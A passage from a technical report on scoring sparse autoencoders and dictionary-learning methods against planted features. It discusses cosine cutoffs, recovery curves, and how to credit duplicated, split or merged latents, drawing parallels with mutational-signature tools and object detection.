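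The two recall columns use different counting rules, any-match at 0.90 and one-to-one at 0.95, but this difference almost certainly explains none of the drop. One latent can match two features at 0.90 only if their cosine with each other is at least 0.62, and the closest pair among 256 random directions in 64 dimensions typically has a cosine just under 0.5. Any-match and one-to-one recall should therefore be equal at each cutoff, and the whole drop should come from raising the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.95.

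Raising the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the rates by factors of four to about 60, but the six combinations keep the same order, apart from ties. The size of an improvement depends much more on the cutoff than its direction does. At λ = 0.001, doubling the number of latents roughly doubled recall at 0.90 but raised it more than twentyfold at 0.95. Someone deciding whether the wider dictionary was worth the extra computation could reach opposite conclusions from these two figures.

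Ranking the dictionaries by median best cosine gives a different order. The median is the cutoff at which recall is 50%, so it is also a point on the recovery curve, but at a cutoff well below 0.90. The 256-latent dictionaries at λ = 0.003 had a slightly higher median than the 512-latent ones, 0.727 against 0.712, but recovered a third fewer features at 0.90. The contrast is sharper between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, both with 256 latents. The stronger penalty gave a higher median, 0.584 against 0.572, but recovered no features at 0.90, while the weaker one recovered about 15.

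#### Longer training and a different optimiser

Longer training didn't raise the 23 features at 0.90 to 0.95, at least for these settings. Plascencia tested this by training the 20 best-aligned autoencoders with 256 latents for another 200,000 updates. The median moved from 0.727 to 0.729, the number of features at 0.90 stayed at about 23, and about one per autoencoder was still above 0.95.

Plascencia also retrained the same combination with batches of 4,096 samples per update, which is closer to how people normally train sparse autoencoders. Training was about 64 times faster, and the median levelled off at 0.739 after some 60,000 updates. Plascencia describes this as the same plateau, which is fair for the median. But the average number of features recovered at the 0.95 cutoff fell from about one per autoencoder to about one for every four autoencoders. The counts are tiny, but this is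 another case in which the median and the strict cutoff indicate different directions of change.

The faster method made it practical to train 20 autoencoders for each of the 165 combinations. None of these 3,300 autoencoders recovered all the features, though the 1,100 with only 128 latents had too few to do so. The best combination, with 512 latents and no nested pairs, had an average recall of 4.6% at the 0.95 cutoff. The best combination in which every feature belonged to a pair reached 4.5%. The problem was designed to study nesting, but no latent in either experiment met its definition of a merge, so nesting made little difference to the best results.

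Full recovery therefore looks unattainable for this design on this data. The low rates depend much more on the cutoff. At 0.90, the 512-latent dictionaries recovered about one feature in seven, which is poor but clearly better than chance, while at 0.95 they recovered about one in 28. All the fits used the same random draw of planted features, so the 20 starting points don't show how much another draw would have changed the results.

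### Reporting a strict and a loose cutoff together

*Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data*, by Valeriya Naumova and Karin Schnass, uses an absolute cosine cutoff of 0.99 for a recovered atom and 0.90 for a potentially recoverable one. The difference between the rates at these two cutoffs is the share of atoms that are close to recovery but fall short of 0.99.

Naumova and Schnass used signals with 256 entries, each mainly a mix of six atoms. One dictionary had 254 perpendicular atoms and the other had 384 random ones. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the entries and compared two versions of an algorithm, one that used the locations of the missing entries and one that ignored them. The version that used the locations recovered more than 95% of the atoms in all but two cases. For the other version, both rates collapsed at around 60% missing data.

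Recall collapsed at 0.90 as well as at 0.99, so most of the learned atoms were far from the planted ones. If it had collapsed only at 0.99, the algorithm might just have needed longer to run.

Naumova and Schnass also explain why some atoms were not recovered even in the easier cases. Two learned atoms sometimes converged to the same planted atom, which left another learned atom as an equal mixture of two planted ones. The mixture's cosine with each of those two is about 0.7, which is below both cutoffs. If this accounts for most of the misses, the best cosines form two clusters, near 1 and near 0.7, and any cutoff between about 0.8 and 0.99 would have given nearly the same recall.

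Calling an atom "potentially recoverable" predicts what the algorithm will do, and a cosine of 0.90 alone can't establish that. Naumova and Schnass have some grounds for the prediction, because once a learned atom is near enough to the planted one, each iteration of the algorithm they build on moves it closer. But Plascencia's autoencoders had about 23 features at 0.90, and doubling the training moved practically none of them to 0.95. For a method like that, "close" would be a safer label.

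### Signatures in cancer genomes

The closest parallel outside AI is in cancer research. Processes that damage DNA, such as tobacco smoke or ultraviolet light, each tend to cause a characteristic mix of mutations. Researchers commonly sort the mutations into 96 types, so each process has a "mutational signature", a list of 96 non-negative numbers giving the share of each type. A tumour's mutation counts are approximately a sum of several signatures in different amounts. Software tools estimate the signatures from the counts of many tumours, which is dictionary learning with non-negative numbers. To test the tools, researchers build artificial tumours from known signatures and match the extracted signatures to the known ones by cosine.

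Omichessan, Severi and Perduca (2019), in *Computational tools to detect signatures of mutational processes in DNA from tumours*, tested six cutoffs for matching extracted signatures to a public catalogue of 30. Earlier studies had used 0.75 or 0.80 without agreeing on either. Omichessan and colleagues simulated tumours that imitated four kinds of cancer, with 50 replicates for each setting. They measured sensitivity, which is recall, and specificity, the share of unused catalogue signatures that a tool correctly left out.

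Both got slightly worse at higher cutoffs, and Omichessan and colleagues concluded that the choice of cutoff had a relatively small effect on overall performance. The number of mutations and the mix of signatures mattered more. Sensitivity could be fairly low when several signatures each made a small contribution.

Even when changing the cutoff has a small effect on the average, it can change how an individual signature is classified. In real lung-cancer data, one extracted signature counted as a known signature at a cutoff of 0.75 and as a new discovery at 0.80. This matters to biologists because a known signature would confirm something in the catalogue, while a new one would suggest an unknown cause of mutations.

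In *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor*, Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger comparison of their own tool, SigProfilerExtractor, with 13 others. They built more than 80,000 artificial genomes and exomes (the protein-coding part of a genome). They counted an extracted signature as a true positive if it matched a planted one with a cosine above 0.90, and as a false positive if its best cosine was lower. On the hardest noise-free tests, which had at least 25 signatures, SigProfilerExtractor had an F1 score of about 0.90 and every other tool was below 0.80.

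Islam and colleagues justify the 0.90 cutoff by how unlikely a chance match is. Two random non-negative lists have an average cosine of 0.75, but the chance that their cosine is 0.90 or more is about 6 in a billion. The chance is 5.7% at a cutoff of 0.80, which is why they did not test lower cutoffs. The tool's lead held at all cutoffs above 0.80.

Even a cutoff of 0.80 is probably too low to take the rates at face value. The 5.7% chance of a random match applies to a single pair of signatures. If a test has 30 planted signatures and we treat the comparisons as independent, a random signature would match at least one of them 83% of the time, and precision would mean very little.

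The cutoff of 0.90 rules out chance matches but can still accept a mixture of signatures as a match. If two signatures have a cosine of 0.75, the average expected by chance, an equal mixture of them has a cosine of 0.94 with each. Real signatures are often less alike, but extraction tools do produce mixtures. Jin, Gulhan and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and sensitive mutational signature analysis with MuSiCal*, planted 13 signatures in artificial skin cancers. SigProfilerExtractor extracted three signatures and their own tool, MuSiCal, extracted nine, most of them mixtures of the planted ones.

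Jin and colleagues therefore broke each extracted signature down into a combination of catalogue signatures and compared that list with the planted ones. A likelihood threshold controls how readily a catalogue signature enters the combination, and changing it does trade precision against recall. They plotted the whole precision–recall curve instead of choosing one threshold. Across 25 tumour types, with ten simulations each, the average area under the curve was 0.929 for MuSiCal and 0.893 for SigProfilerExtractor. Each tool won the benchmark run by its own developers, so both results should be read with some caution.

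With sparse autoencoders too, the ranking of tools can be stable even when their rates are not. Raising a cosine cutoff can lower a tool's recall and precision but never raise them, and if all the tools lose matches at similar rates, the best one still ranks first. Plascencia's six combinations behaved this way between 0.90 and 0.95, but their order at the median was different. A ranking's stability therefore needs checking over the range of cutoffs that matter, which takes only a plot.

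### Plotting and reporting the curve

An experimenter can report all of this in one figure:

1. Choose two or three cutoffs before training, each for a stated reason. For example, 0.90 might suit rough detection, while 0.97 limits a single contaminant to a quarter of the feature's weight.
2. After training, sort the planted features' best cosines from highest to lowest. Plot the *k*-th value on the horizontal axis against *k*/*m* on the vertical axis, which traces the recovery curve.
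3. Add the curve for a random dictionary with the same number of latents.
4. Mark the chosen cutoffs on the plot, and give recall and precision at each of them in the text, with the counting rule.
5. Repeat the training with several seeds and show the spread.

It helps to plot the angle instead of the cosine on the horizontal axis, because cosines from 0.9 to 1 take up only a tenth of a cosine axis but cover 26 of the 90 degrees between a perfect match and a right angle. Most of the arguments about cutoffs concern this range. Showing only a favourable part of the curve would defeat the plot's purpose. *How good are detection proposals, really?* (2014) compared three ways of plotting the recall of object-detection methods, found that different plots favoured different methods, and warned that showing only part of a curve can mislead.

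With about five seeds, the simplest way to show the spread is to draw every curve. With more, a shaded band is easier to read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* computes such bands by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing runs at random, with replacement, and recomputing the curve. It redraws the runs separately for each game. For planted features, the experimenter should instead redraw whole dictionaries, because one training run produces the best cosines of all the features together, and two features may have competed for the same latent.

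A small number of seeds can also miss rare outcomes. Plascencia calculates that zero full recoveries in 20 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 14%. New seeds for the starting weights cover only one source of random variation. Drawing new planted features for some runs would show whether the result depends on an unusually easy or difficult set of directions. If two methods are being compared, each pair of runs should use the same planted features and data. The experimenter can then plot the difference in recall at every cutoff, with its own band, and see where it changes sign.

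## Crediting duplicated, split and merged features

A recovery curve depends only on each planted feature's best cosine, so ten extra copies of one latent leave the curve unchanged. A single latent halfway between two features can give both a best cosine of about 0.7. An experimenter has to determine whether the dictionary duplicated, split or merged the features before deciding whether such latents deserve credit.

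### Duplicates, splits and merges as vectors

Take three planted features at right angles: f = (1, 0, 0), g = (0, 1, 0) and h = (0, 0, 1).

| Case | Latents | When they fire | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate latents | (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.1) | Both fire whenever f is present | 0.995 with f |
| Split feature | (1, 0.4, 0) and (1, 0, 0.4) | One fires when f occurs with g, the other when f occurs with h | 0.93 with f |
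| Merged latent | (1, 1, 0) | Fires when f or g is present | 0.71 with f and with g |

At a cutoff of 0.9, the duplicates and the split look the same in the table of cosines, because two latents match f in both cases. They can be told apart only by their firing records, since on samples that contain f, the duplicates usually fire together and the two halves of a split rarely do.

### Doubled atoms and mixtures in Schnass's experiment

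Duplicates and merged latents can occur in pairs, as in Naumova and Schnass's tests with missing data. In *Dictionary learning*, Schnass (2018) planted 48 atoms in 32 dimensions, chosen so that no two had an absolute cosine above 0.18. Each signal mixed two atoms in nearly equal amounts, with a little noise. The ITKrM algorithm then learned a 48-atom dictionary over 25 rounds, each with 20,000 new signals. From ten random starting points, it recovered 46 atoms four times and 44 atoms six times.

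The number of missing atoms was always even. Whenever 2*n* atoms were missing, the dictionary contained *n* other atoms twice, and *n* of its learned atoms were equal mixtures of two missing ones. A run that recovered 46 atoms had therefore learned 45 of them once and one of them twice, and its remaining atom was a mixture of the two missing ones.

The next table scores both kinds of run at 0.99, the cutoff that Schnass uses in later experiments, and at 0.7.

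| Atoms recovered | Cutoff | Any-match recall | One-to-one recall | Any-match precision | One-to-one precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.99 | 46/48 | 46/48 | 47/48 | 46/48 |
| 46 | 0.7 | 48/48 | 47/48 | 48/48 | 47/48 |
| 44 | 0.99 | 44/48 | 44/48 | 46/48 | 44/48 |
| 44 | 0.7 | 48/48 | 46/48 | 48/48 | 46/48 |

An equal mixture has a cosine of at least 1/√2, or 0.707, with each of its two atoms, so it matches both at a cutoff of 0.7. Any-match counting therefore gives all ten runs perfect recall and precision, although every run is missing at least two atoms. One-to-one counting still credits each mixture with one atom, rather than two. The scores at 0.7 are also sensitive to small changes in the mixture. If the two atoms are perpendicular, making one of them just over 2% weaker pushes the mixture's cosine with that atom below 0.7.

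#### Why the algorithm gets stuck

For each signal, ITKrM picks the two learned atoms whose inner products with the signal are largest in absolute value. It computes the residual, the part of the signal that those two atoms can't reconstruct. It then moves each picked atom towards the residual plus the atom's own part of the signal, averaged over all the signals for which that atom was picked.

Suppose the planted atoms are all perpendicular, and the dictionary has two copies of atom A and one equal mixture of B and C.

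1. When a signal contains B but not C, ITKrM picks the mixture, because nothing else in the dictionary resembles B. The mixture accounts for (B + C)/2 and leaves a residual of (B − C)/2. These add up to B, so the signal pulls the mixture towards B.
2. Signals with C but not B pull it equally hard towards C. They are just as common, so the average is B + C again.
3. When a signal contains A, ITKrM often picks both copies of A and leaves out the signal's other atom. That atom becomes the residual, but its sign relative to A is random, so its effect averages out and both copies stay where they are.

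A mixture that drifts towards B also remains a mixture. As long as ITKrM still picks it for signals that contain C, the sums in steps 1 and 2 don't change, and the next update restores the balance between B and C. Signals that contain both B and C could help to separate them, but only about one signal in 1,128 contains both. Schnass gives this argument as a proof sketch for noiseless signals, and it fits the pattern in all ten runs.

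The residuals can also be used to fix the duplicates, because they mostly point along B − C. Schnass learned replacement atoms from them and swapped one in whenever two learned atoms had too high a cosine with each other. In a larger test with 192 atoms in 128 dimensions, plain ITKrM missed about 1% of the atoms, and replacing duplicates with random atoms reduced this to about 0.1%. Using replacements learned from the residuals led to full recovery within 55 iterations. Duplicates like these can be fixed during training, which is a good reason to use a score that reveals them.

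Sometimes a merge is the best available outcome. Schnass notes that a dictionary one atom too small can at best learn all but two of the planted atoms and an equal mixture of those two. With 47 learned atoms for 48 planted ones, recall at a strict cutoff would be 46/48, below the ceiling of 47/48 set by the dictionary's size. The gap could be much larger in SynthSAEBench's narrow dictionaries, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still count mixing as a failure there because they want methods that recover features cleanly even when latents are scarce.

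### When a split earns several credits or none

Suppose a planted feature f always occurs with exactly one of three context features, c₁, c₂ or c₃, and the context is α times as strong as f. A single latent along f + αc₁ can reconstruct a sample of f and c₁, while a dictionary of exact features would need two. Sparsity pressure can therefore produce three latents, one for each context. Each has a cosine of 1/√(1 + α²) with f.

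| α | Cosine with f | Latents that match f at 0.9 | Is f found? | Cosine of the three latents' average with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 3 of 3 | Yes | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 3 of 3 | Yes | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0 of 3 | No | 0.96 |

When α is below 0.48, any-match counting treats all three latents as correct, while one-to-one counting treats one as correct and two as surplus. Above 0.48, both rules treat f as missing and all three latents as wrong, even though the latents fire on the same samples in every row. The last column shows that the latents still represent f well as a group, because averaging them reduces the contribution of each one's context.

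### Absorption and the pet, cat and dog example

Hierarchies can make splits more severe, because a child feature never occurs without its parent and may be just as strong. One result is called "absorption", but researchers use the word differently. Plascencia, summarising earlier work, uses it for an autoencoder that learns "animal except dog" and "dog" instead of "animal" and "dog". *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) uses it for a parent and its children collapsing into one shared direction, which this report calls a merged latent.

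The two kinds of absorption can score quite differently. An "animal except dog" latent may point in exactly the same direction as the animal feature, so the feature counts toward recall at any cutoff even though the latent never fires for dogs.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out what a dictionary should learn when it has one, two or three latents to spend on a small family. The planted features are pet, cat and dog. Each sample contains pet and either cat or dog, all at equal strength. If the features are perpendicular, the best latents have these cosines:

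| Latents available | Direction | Cosine with pet | Cosine with cat | Cosine with dog | Fires for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 pet + cat + dog | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 | All pets |
| Two | pet + cat | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | Cats |
| | pet + dog | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | Dogs |
| Three | pet | 1 | 0 | 0 | All pets |
| | cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | Cats |
| | dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | Dogs |

The two-latent dictionary reconstructs every sample exactly, but neither latent fires for pets in general. It uses only one active latent per sample, while the three-latent dictionary uses two, so a tight limit on active latents can favour the mixed pairs even when there is room for all three features.

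How recall changes as the family gets more latents depends on the cutoff:

| Cutoff and counting rule | One latent | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, either rule | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| 0.8, either rule | 1/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| 0.7, one-to-one | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| 0.7, any match | 1/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

At a cutoff of 0.8, going from one latent to two seems to lose the only feature the dictionary had found. At 0.7 with any-match counting, the same change seems to recover every feature in the family, even though pet has no latent of its own.

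Peng and colleagues found that a parent feature similarly disappeared and returned in autoencoders trained on the outputs of a Google text-embedding model. They used latents from their largest dictionary as stand-ins for planted features. The parent was "starts with a", and its children were two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap".

In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the words in each of four child groups. With 2,048 latents, the best "a" latent fired on only 24% of "ab" words and 34% of "ap" words, and the latents for those two groups each included part of the "a" direction. With 131,072 latents, a single latent again fired on at least 93% of the words in every group.

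The "a" latent in the 2,048-latent dictionary still had a weight of 0.92 on the "a" direction, so a score based on directions would probably have missed the problem. The temporary loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per input as the largest one. They suspect the main cause was overly tight sparsity.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general explanation of splitting. It finds that dictionary learning tends to keep features intact when switching one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. The pet feature appears to fail this condition, because switching it off forces cat and dog to zero.

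#### A correct child latent with the wrong direction

Scores based on directions can also be too harsh on a hierarchy. Because pet is active whenever cat is, the dictionary can move some of the pet direction from one latent to the other without changing the reconstruction. Writing *z* for the strengths and *s* for the amount moved,

$$z_{\text{pet}}\,\text{pet} + z_{\text{cat}}\,\text{cat} = (z_{\text{pet}} + s\,z_{\text{cat}})\,\text{pet} + z_{\text{cat}}\,(\text{cat} - s\,\text{pet}).$$

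For any *s* ≥ 0, both latents fire on exactly the right samples. But the cat latent points along cat − *s* pet, so its cosine with cat is 1/√(1 + *s*²). At *s* = 0.5 the cosine is 0.89, which fails a cutoff of 0.9.

In their simulations with planted families, Peng and colleagues correct for this by removing the parent's direction from both the child and the latent before comparing them. The latent cat − *s* pet then becomes cat, with a cosine of 1. This correction alone would be too lenient, because pet + cat also becomes cat. They therefore credit a family only if three different latents match the parent and the two corrected children, each with an absolute cosine of at least 0.9. In the example, the two-latent dictionary fails because no latent matches pet, and the three-latent dictionary passes for any value of *s*.

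Directions were less stable than firing patterns in these simulations. At one typical setting, about 62% of the latents in a 128-latent dictionary had a match by direction in every larger dictionary. By firing pattern, the share averaged at least 92% at every size tested. This may be partly because a child's direction is free to shift.

#### When a whole family shares one latent

Zhang derives when it is cheaper for a family to share a single direction. Suppose *k* children are active together, each child differs from the shared direction by a residual of length α, and each active latent costs λ. The shared direction is cheaper when

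$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

Using *k* child latents gives a loss of *k*λ with no error, while using one shared latent gives a loss of λ plus a squared error of *k*α² if the residuals are perpendicular. With two active children and α = 0.4, sharing gives the lower loss once λ exceeds 0.32.

If each child's direction is the shared direction plus such a residual, the shared latent has a cosine of 0.93 with every child at α = 0.4. Any-match counting with a cutoff of 0.9 would then count all the children as recovered by that one latent. A strict cutoff prevents this only when the planted features are far enough apart, and these children, whose cosine with one another is 0.86, are too close.

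### Features that usually occur in pairs

Autoencoders can merge features that have no hierarchy. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, used two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes. Every sample contained one feature from each set, and the four combinations were equally common. A tiny network compressed the four features into two dimensions. It stored each set as a pair of opposite directions, so the four features formed a cross.

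The autoencoders that Anders and colleagues trained on this network mostly learned the diagonals of the cross, which are the combinations. Of the five autoencoders in their first example, only one found any true feature. Changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty did not reliably fix this. Letting the strengths of the two features vary independently made the learned combinations even cleaner.

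An L1 penalty helps explain the result. If both features have a strength of 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while one diagonal latent has an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. For a sample with a single feature, the penalty is lower with the feature's own latent, which has an activation of 1, than with two diagonal latents, which total about 1.41. Yet the autoencoders still learned combinations in many cases when 75% of samples contained only one feature, so the penalty is probably not the whole explanation.

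Four latents along the diagonals would be a difficult case for any counting rule. Each has a cosine of 0.707 with its two neighboring features, so recall and precision are both zero at a cutoff of 0.75 and both 4/4 at 0.7. One-to-one counting doesn't change the 4/4 scores, because each latent can pair with the next feature around the circle. It detects a merge only if some feature or latent is left unmatched.

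Comparing the latents with one another doesn't help either, because the angles between the diagonals are the same as those between the true features. Anders and colleagues tried penalizing cosines between latents, but this didn't lead to the true features. These cosines are more informative when one feature is mixed into many latents. For perpendicular features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this kind of mixing raises the average absolute cosine between latents. For example, pet + cat and pet + dog have a cosine of 0.5, while cat and dog have a cosine of 0.

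### Plascencia's tests for merges and splits

The protocol that Plascencia followed gives exact definitions of merges and splits. With every direction scaled to length one, a live latent *u* merges features *i* and *k* if its cosine with each is at most 0.9 and

$$\lVert u - \alpha v_i - \beta v_k \rVert \le 0.05 \quad \text{for some } \alpha, \beta \ge 0.1.$$

A feature is split if at least two live latents have a cosine of 0.95 or more with it. This is a test for duplicates in the terms used here, because it doesn't check whether the latents fire on different samples. Applying both tests to the earlier examples gives some surprising results:

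| Latents | Merge? | Split? |
|---|---|---|
| Two exact copies of f | No | Yes |
| f + 0.4c₁ and f + 0.4c₂ | No, cosine with f is 0.93 | No, cosine with f is below 0.95 |
| f + 0.5c₁ and f + 0.5c₂ | Yes, both latents | No |
| pet + cat | Yes | No |
| 2 pet + cat + dog | No, a third feature is left over | No |

A feature split between contexts at α = 0.4 passes neither test, and at α = 0.5 it counts as two merges. The merge test is also strict, because a distance of 0.05 allows only 0.25% of a latent's squared length to lie outside the plane of the two features. A merged latent with even a small amount of a third feature can therefore fail.

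The test found no merges in Plascencia's autoencoders, but many of their latents were probably blends of several features, which it doesn't count as merges.

Splits appeared only in dictionaries with 512 latents for the 256 features. In the main experiment, 5 of the 20 autoencoders of that size had one. The 256-latent autoencoders matched so few features at 0.95 that there was little opportunity for any feature to have two matching latents. Their lack of splits is therefore weak evidence that sparse autoencoders are less prone to duplicates than the dictionaries in Schnass's runs, where duplicates appeared even without spare atoms.

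### The crediting rules on one dictionary

Suppose an experimenter plants six perpendicular features: dog, Paris, travel, history, salt and pepper. Every sample with Paris also contains either travel or history. The dictionary has seven latents:

- two copies of dog;
- Paris + α travel, which fires when Paris occurs with travel;
- Paris + α history, which fires when Paris occurs with history;
- travel;
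- history;
- salt + pepper.

The next table scores the dictionary at a cutoff of 0.9 for two values of α.

| Rule | Recall, α = 0.4 | Precision, α = 0.4 | Recall, α = 0.5 | Precision, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any match | 4/6 | 6/7 | 3/6 | 4/7 |
| One-to-one | 4/6 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 3/7 |
| Fractional shares | 4/6 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 3/7 |
| Any match, with a duplicate rate | 4/6 | 6/7, of which 2/7 surplus | 3/6 | 4/7, of which 1/7 surplus |
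| Group credit | 4/6 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 6/7 |

#### Any match

This rule works well for inspecting latents one at a time. It is also the easiest to compute, and Korznikov and colleagues use it for recall. But it doesn't penalize the second copy of dog, and at a cutoff of 0.7 the salt + pepper latent would raise recall to 6/6 for both values of α.

#### One-to-one and the object-detection precedent

Object-detection researchers faced the same question and chose the stricter answer. In the PASCAL VOC challenge, five detections of one object counted as one correct detection and four false ones, and entrants were responsible for filtering out repeats. This makes sense for photographs, because a second box around the same car adds no information and makes any count of the cars wrong.

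The precedent fits duplicate latents well, because a second copy of dog uses up a latent that could have separated salt from pepper. The precedent fits splits less well, because the two Paris latents fire on different samples. One-to-one counting at α = 0.4 gives the spare Paris latent the same score as the salt + pepper latent, although the Paris latent is much closer to a planted feature.

There is also no obvious way to choose which duplicate to count as correct. Object detectors give each box a confidence score, so the highest-scoring box can be credited, but latents have no such score. The choice doesn't affect the rates, but it does affect which latents are listed as faulty. A sensible tie-break, suggested by Schnass's replacement procedure, is to keep whichever of two similar atoms the algorithm uses more often.

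Peng and colleagues also compare dictionaries using a stricter version, exclusive matching, which counts a pair only if neither member has another partner above the cutoff. In the example, it would count only travel and history, so recall would be 2/6, and dog would get no credit because it was found twice. That makes it a poor measure of recall, but comparing it with the one-to-one rate shows how many matches are ambiguous. For autoencoders trained on different text, they found that 26–59% of directions matched one-to-one at a cutoff of 0.7 and 25–57% matched exclusively, so few of the matches were ambiguous.

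#### Fractional shares

Each planted feature is worth one point, split equally among the latents that match it. If two latents match the dog feature, each gets half a point, so neither has to be chosen as the correct match. If no latent matches more than one feature, the total equals the number of features found, and precision is the same as with one-to-one counting. A latent that matches several features could score more than 1, so its score needs to be capped at 1.

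One could also give salt and pepper half a point each for their shared latent. Recall would rise to 5/6 at α = 0.4, but a dictionary that found five features cleanly would have the same recall. Wolf and Jolion (2005) raised a similar objection to object-detection scores based on the area of overlap, which make it hard to tell intuitively how many objects a program found. Fractions are more useful for dividing credit among latents than for counting the features a dictionary found.

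#### A separate duplicate rate

The duplicate rate is the number of matched latents minus the number of features they match, divided by the total number of latents. Subtracting it from any-match precision gives one-to-one precision, as long as no latent matches two features. Reporting both the duplicate rate and any-match precision shows that, at α = 0.4, two of the seven latents are surplus and one matches nothing, whereas one-to-one precision counts all three as errors. Reporting both is probably the best default, although the duplicate rate still counts a split as duplication unless the experimenter also checks the firing records.

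SynthSAEBench shows why a separate rate is useful. A duplicate lowers the benchmark's one-to-one average of cosines because it must be paired with a leftover feature. But two good copies both get full credit for when they fire, and only the uniqueness score identifies duplication as the problem.

#### Credit for a group

Under group credit, the experimenter credits a feature if a group of latents represents it jointly. In the table, a group passes if its latents together fire on the feature's samples and on no others, and their average direction has a cosine of at least 0.9 with the feature. The average of the two Paris latents has a cosine of 0.96 with Paris at α = 0.4 and 0.94 at α = 0.5. Group credit is the only rule in the table whose result is the same at both values of α.

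Group credit is also the easiest rule to make too lenient. If any weighted combination of latents could earn credit, six independent latents could reconstruct all six features exactly, however mixed the latents were. The experimenter therefore needs to fix the largest allowed group and the firing test before training. Group credit can also hide a practical inconvenience, because someone who wants to detect Paris has to know that it takes two latents.

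#### Whether a useful subdivision is an error

One can reasonably object to penalising splits at all, because the planted list is only one way to describe the data, and someone studying a real model may find "Paris in travel writing" more useful than "Paris". Anders and colleagues similarly concede that when two features in their toy data always occur together at matching strengths, the pair is probably a more natural description than the features they planted.

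An experimenter with planted features can test this defence. The generator determines which combinations are common, so the experimenter can put their directions in a second list and report recall against it separately. The two Paris latents would match directions in that list exactly. If salt and pepper occur independently, their shared latent would match nothing in either list, and there would be little reason to call it a useful subdivision.

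## Which features and latents belong in the count

A dictionary that matches 297 of 3,200 planted features has a recall of 9%. If the experimenter counts only features that occur in at least 1% of samples, the same 297 matches can give a recall of 50%, with the same cosines, cutoff and counting rule. The score also depends on which latents are counted, and some latents that match a feature never fire for it.

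### Common and rare features

The 297 matches come from the harder version of the test by Korznikov and colleagues. In the version described earlier, with 3,200 equally common features, BatchTopK matched 3 of them and TopK matched 99.9%. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka recovered 0.03%, or one feature.

The harder version kept the same numbers of features, dimensions and latents but gave each feature its own frequency, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale. The rarest features occurred about once in 316,000 samples and the most common about once in 16. TopK's recall fell to 43%. The other three designs recovered between 7% and 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

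An early version of the paper gives a cutoff of 0.8 for the 7% and 9% figures. The later version repeats those figures and adds TopK's 43% without stating a cutoff, so 0.8 presumably applies to all three.

The 71% of variance explained cannot be attributed to the 9% of features recovered, because BatchTopK explained 67% in the equal-frequency version while recovering almost no features. With unequal frequencies, TopK recovered fewer than half as many features as it had with equal ones, while BatchTopK went from 3 to 297, probably because a few hundred common features are easier to recover than 3,200 equally common ones.

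Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simplified data because, on a real language model, TopK autoencoders with partly random parameters scored close to fully trained ones, as the other designs did. This is a fair warning against choosing TopK based on the planted test. But nobody can measure recovery on a real model, so those scores don't show that TopK recovers features no better than the other designs there.

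### Recall weighted by frequency

Plain recall gives a feature that occurs once in 316,000 samples the same weight as one that occurs once in 16. The alternative is to weight each planted feature by its frequency $p_i$, the share of samples that contain it. With $c_i$ for the feature's best cosine,

$$\text{Weighted recall}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i p_i \,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Suppose four features occur in 40%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5% of samples. A dictionary that finds only the most common one has a plain recall of 1/4 and a weighted recall of 40/50, or 80%. A dictionary that finds the other three has a plain recall of 3/4 and a weighted recall of 20%.

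Plain recall is the fraction of planted features that have a matching latent in the dictionary. Weighted recall is the probability that, when a feature is active, the dictionary has a latent pointing along it. Someone who wants to describe typical samples needs the weighted figure. It is little use to someone looking for a rare feature, because a dictionary can miss every rare feature and still score above 90%.

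The frequencies in the harder test are known, so we can calculate how much the choice changes its results. The table assumes that each dictionary recovered exactly the most frequent features, so every figure below the first row is an upper limit.

| Features counted | Number | JumpReLU | BatchTopK | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 3,200 | 7% | 9% | 43% |
| In at least 0.1% of samples | about 1,340 | 17% | 22% | 100% |
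| In at least 1% of samples | about 595 | 38% | 50% | 100% |
| All, weighted by frequency | 3,200 | 50% | 60% | 99% |

TopK misses 57% of the features, but those features could account for as little as 1.4% of all occurrences. In these data, a feature's share of occurrences is nearly its share of the variance, because all feature strengths come from the same distribution. Weighted recall therefore tends to favour the same features as reconstruction, and it can likewise hide a failure to recover rare features.

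Leaving out the rarest features is sometimes justified. The rarest features here would appear about three times each in a million training samples, and it seems unreasonable to fault a method for not learning a direction from three examples. An experimenter could decide in advance to count only features with, say, at least 100 expected occurrences in the training data. This justification doesn't apply to SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the lowest frequency at 0.05% and train on 200 million samples, so even the rarest feature should appear about 100,000 times.

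### Why rare features are harder to learn

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by splitting 384 planted features into a strong half and a weak half. They placed the features in 100 dimensions, mixed three into each sample, and trained 1,024 latents. Their basic algorithm, bias adaptation, adjusts each latent's offset until the latent fires on a chosen share of samples. A grouped version sets a different target share for each group of latents.

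They then made the weak features progressively rarer. Both algorithms did worse on the weak half than on the strong half. The basic algorithm's recovery dropped sharply once the weak features occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the strong ones, but the grouped version still learned a fair portion of them even at ratios below 0.1. This fits the paper's theory that a latent tends to learn features whose frequency suits its target.

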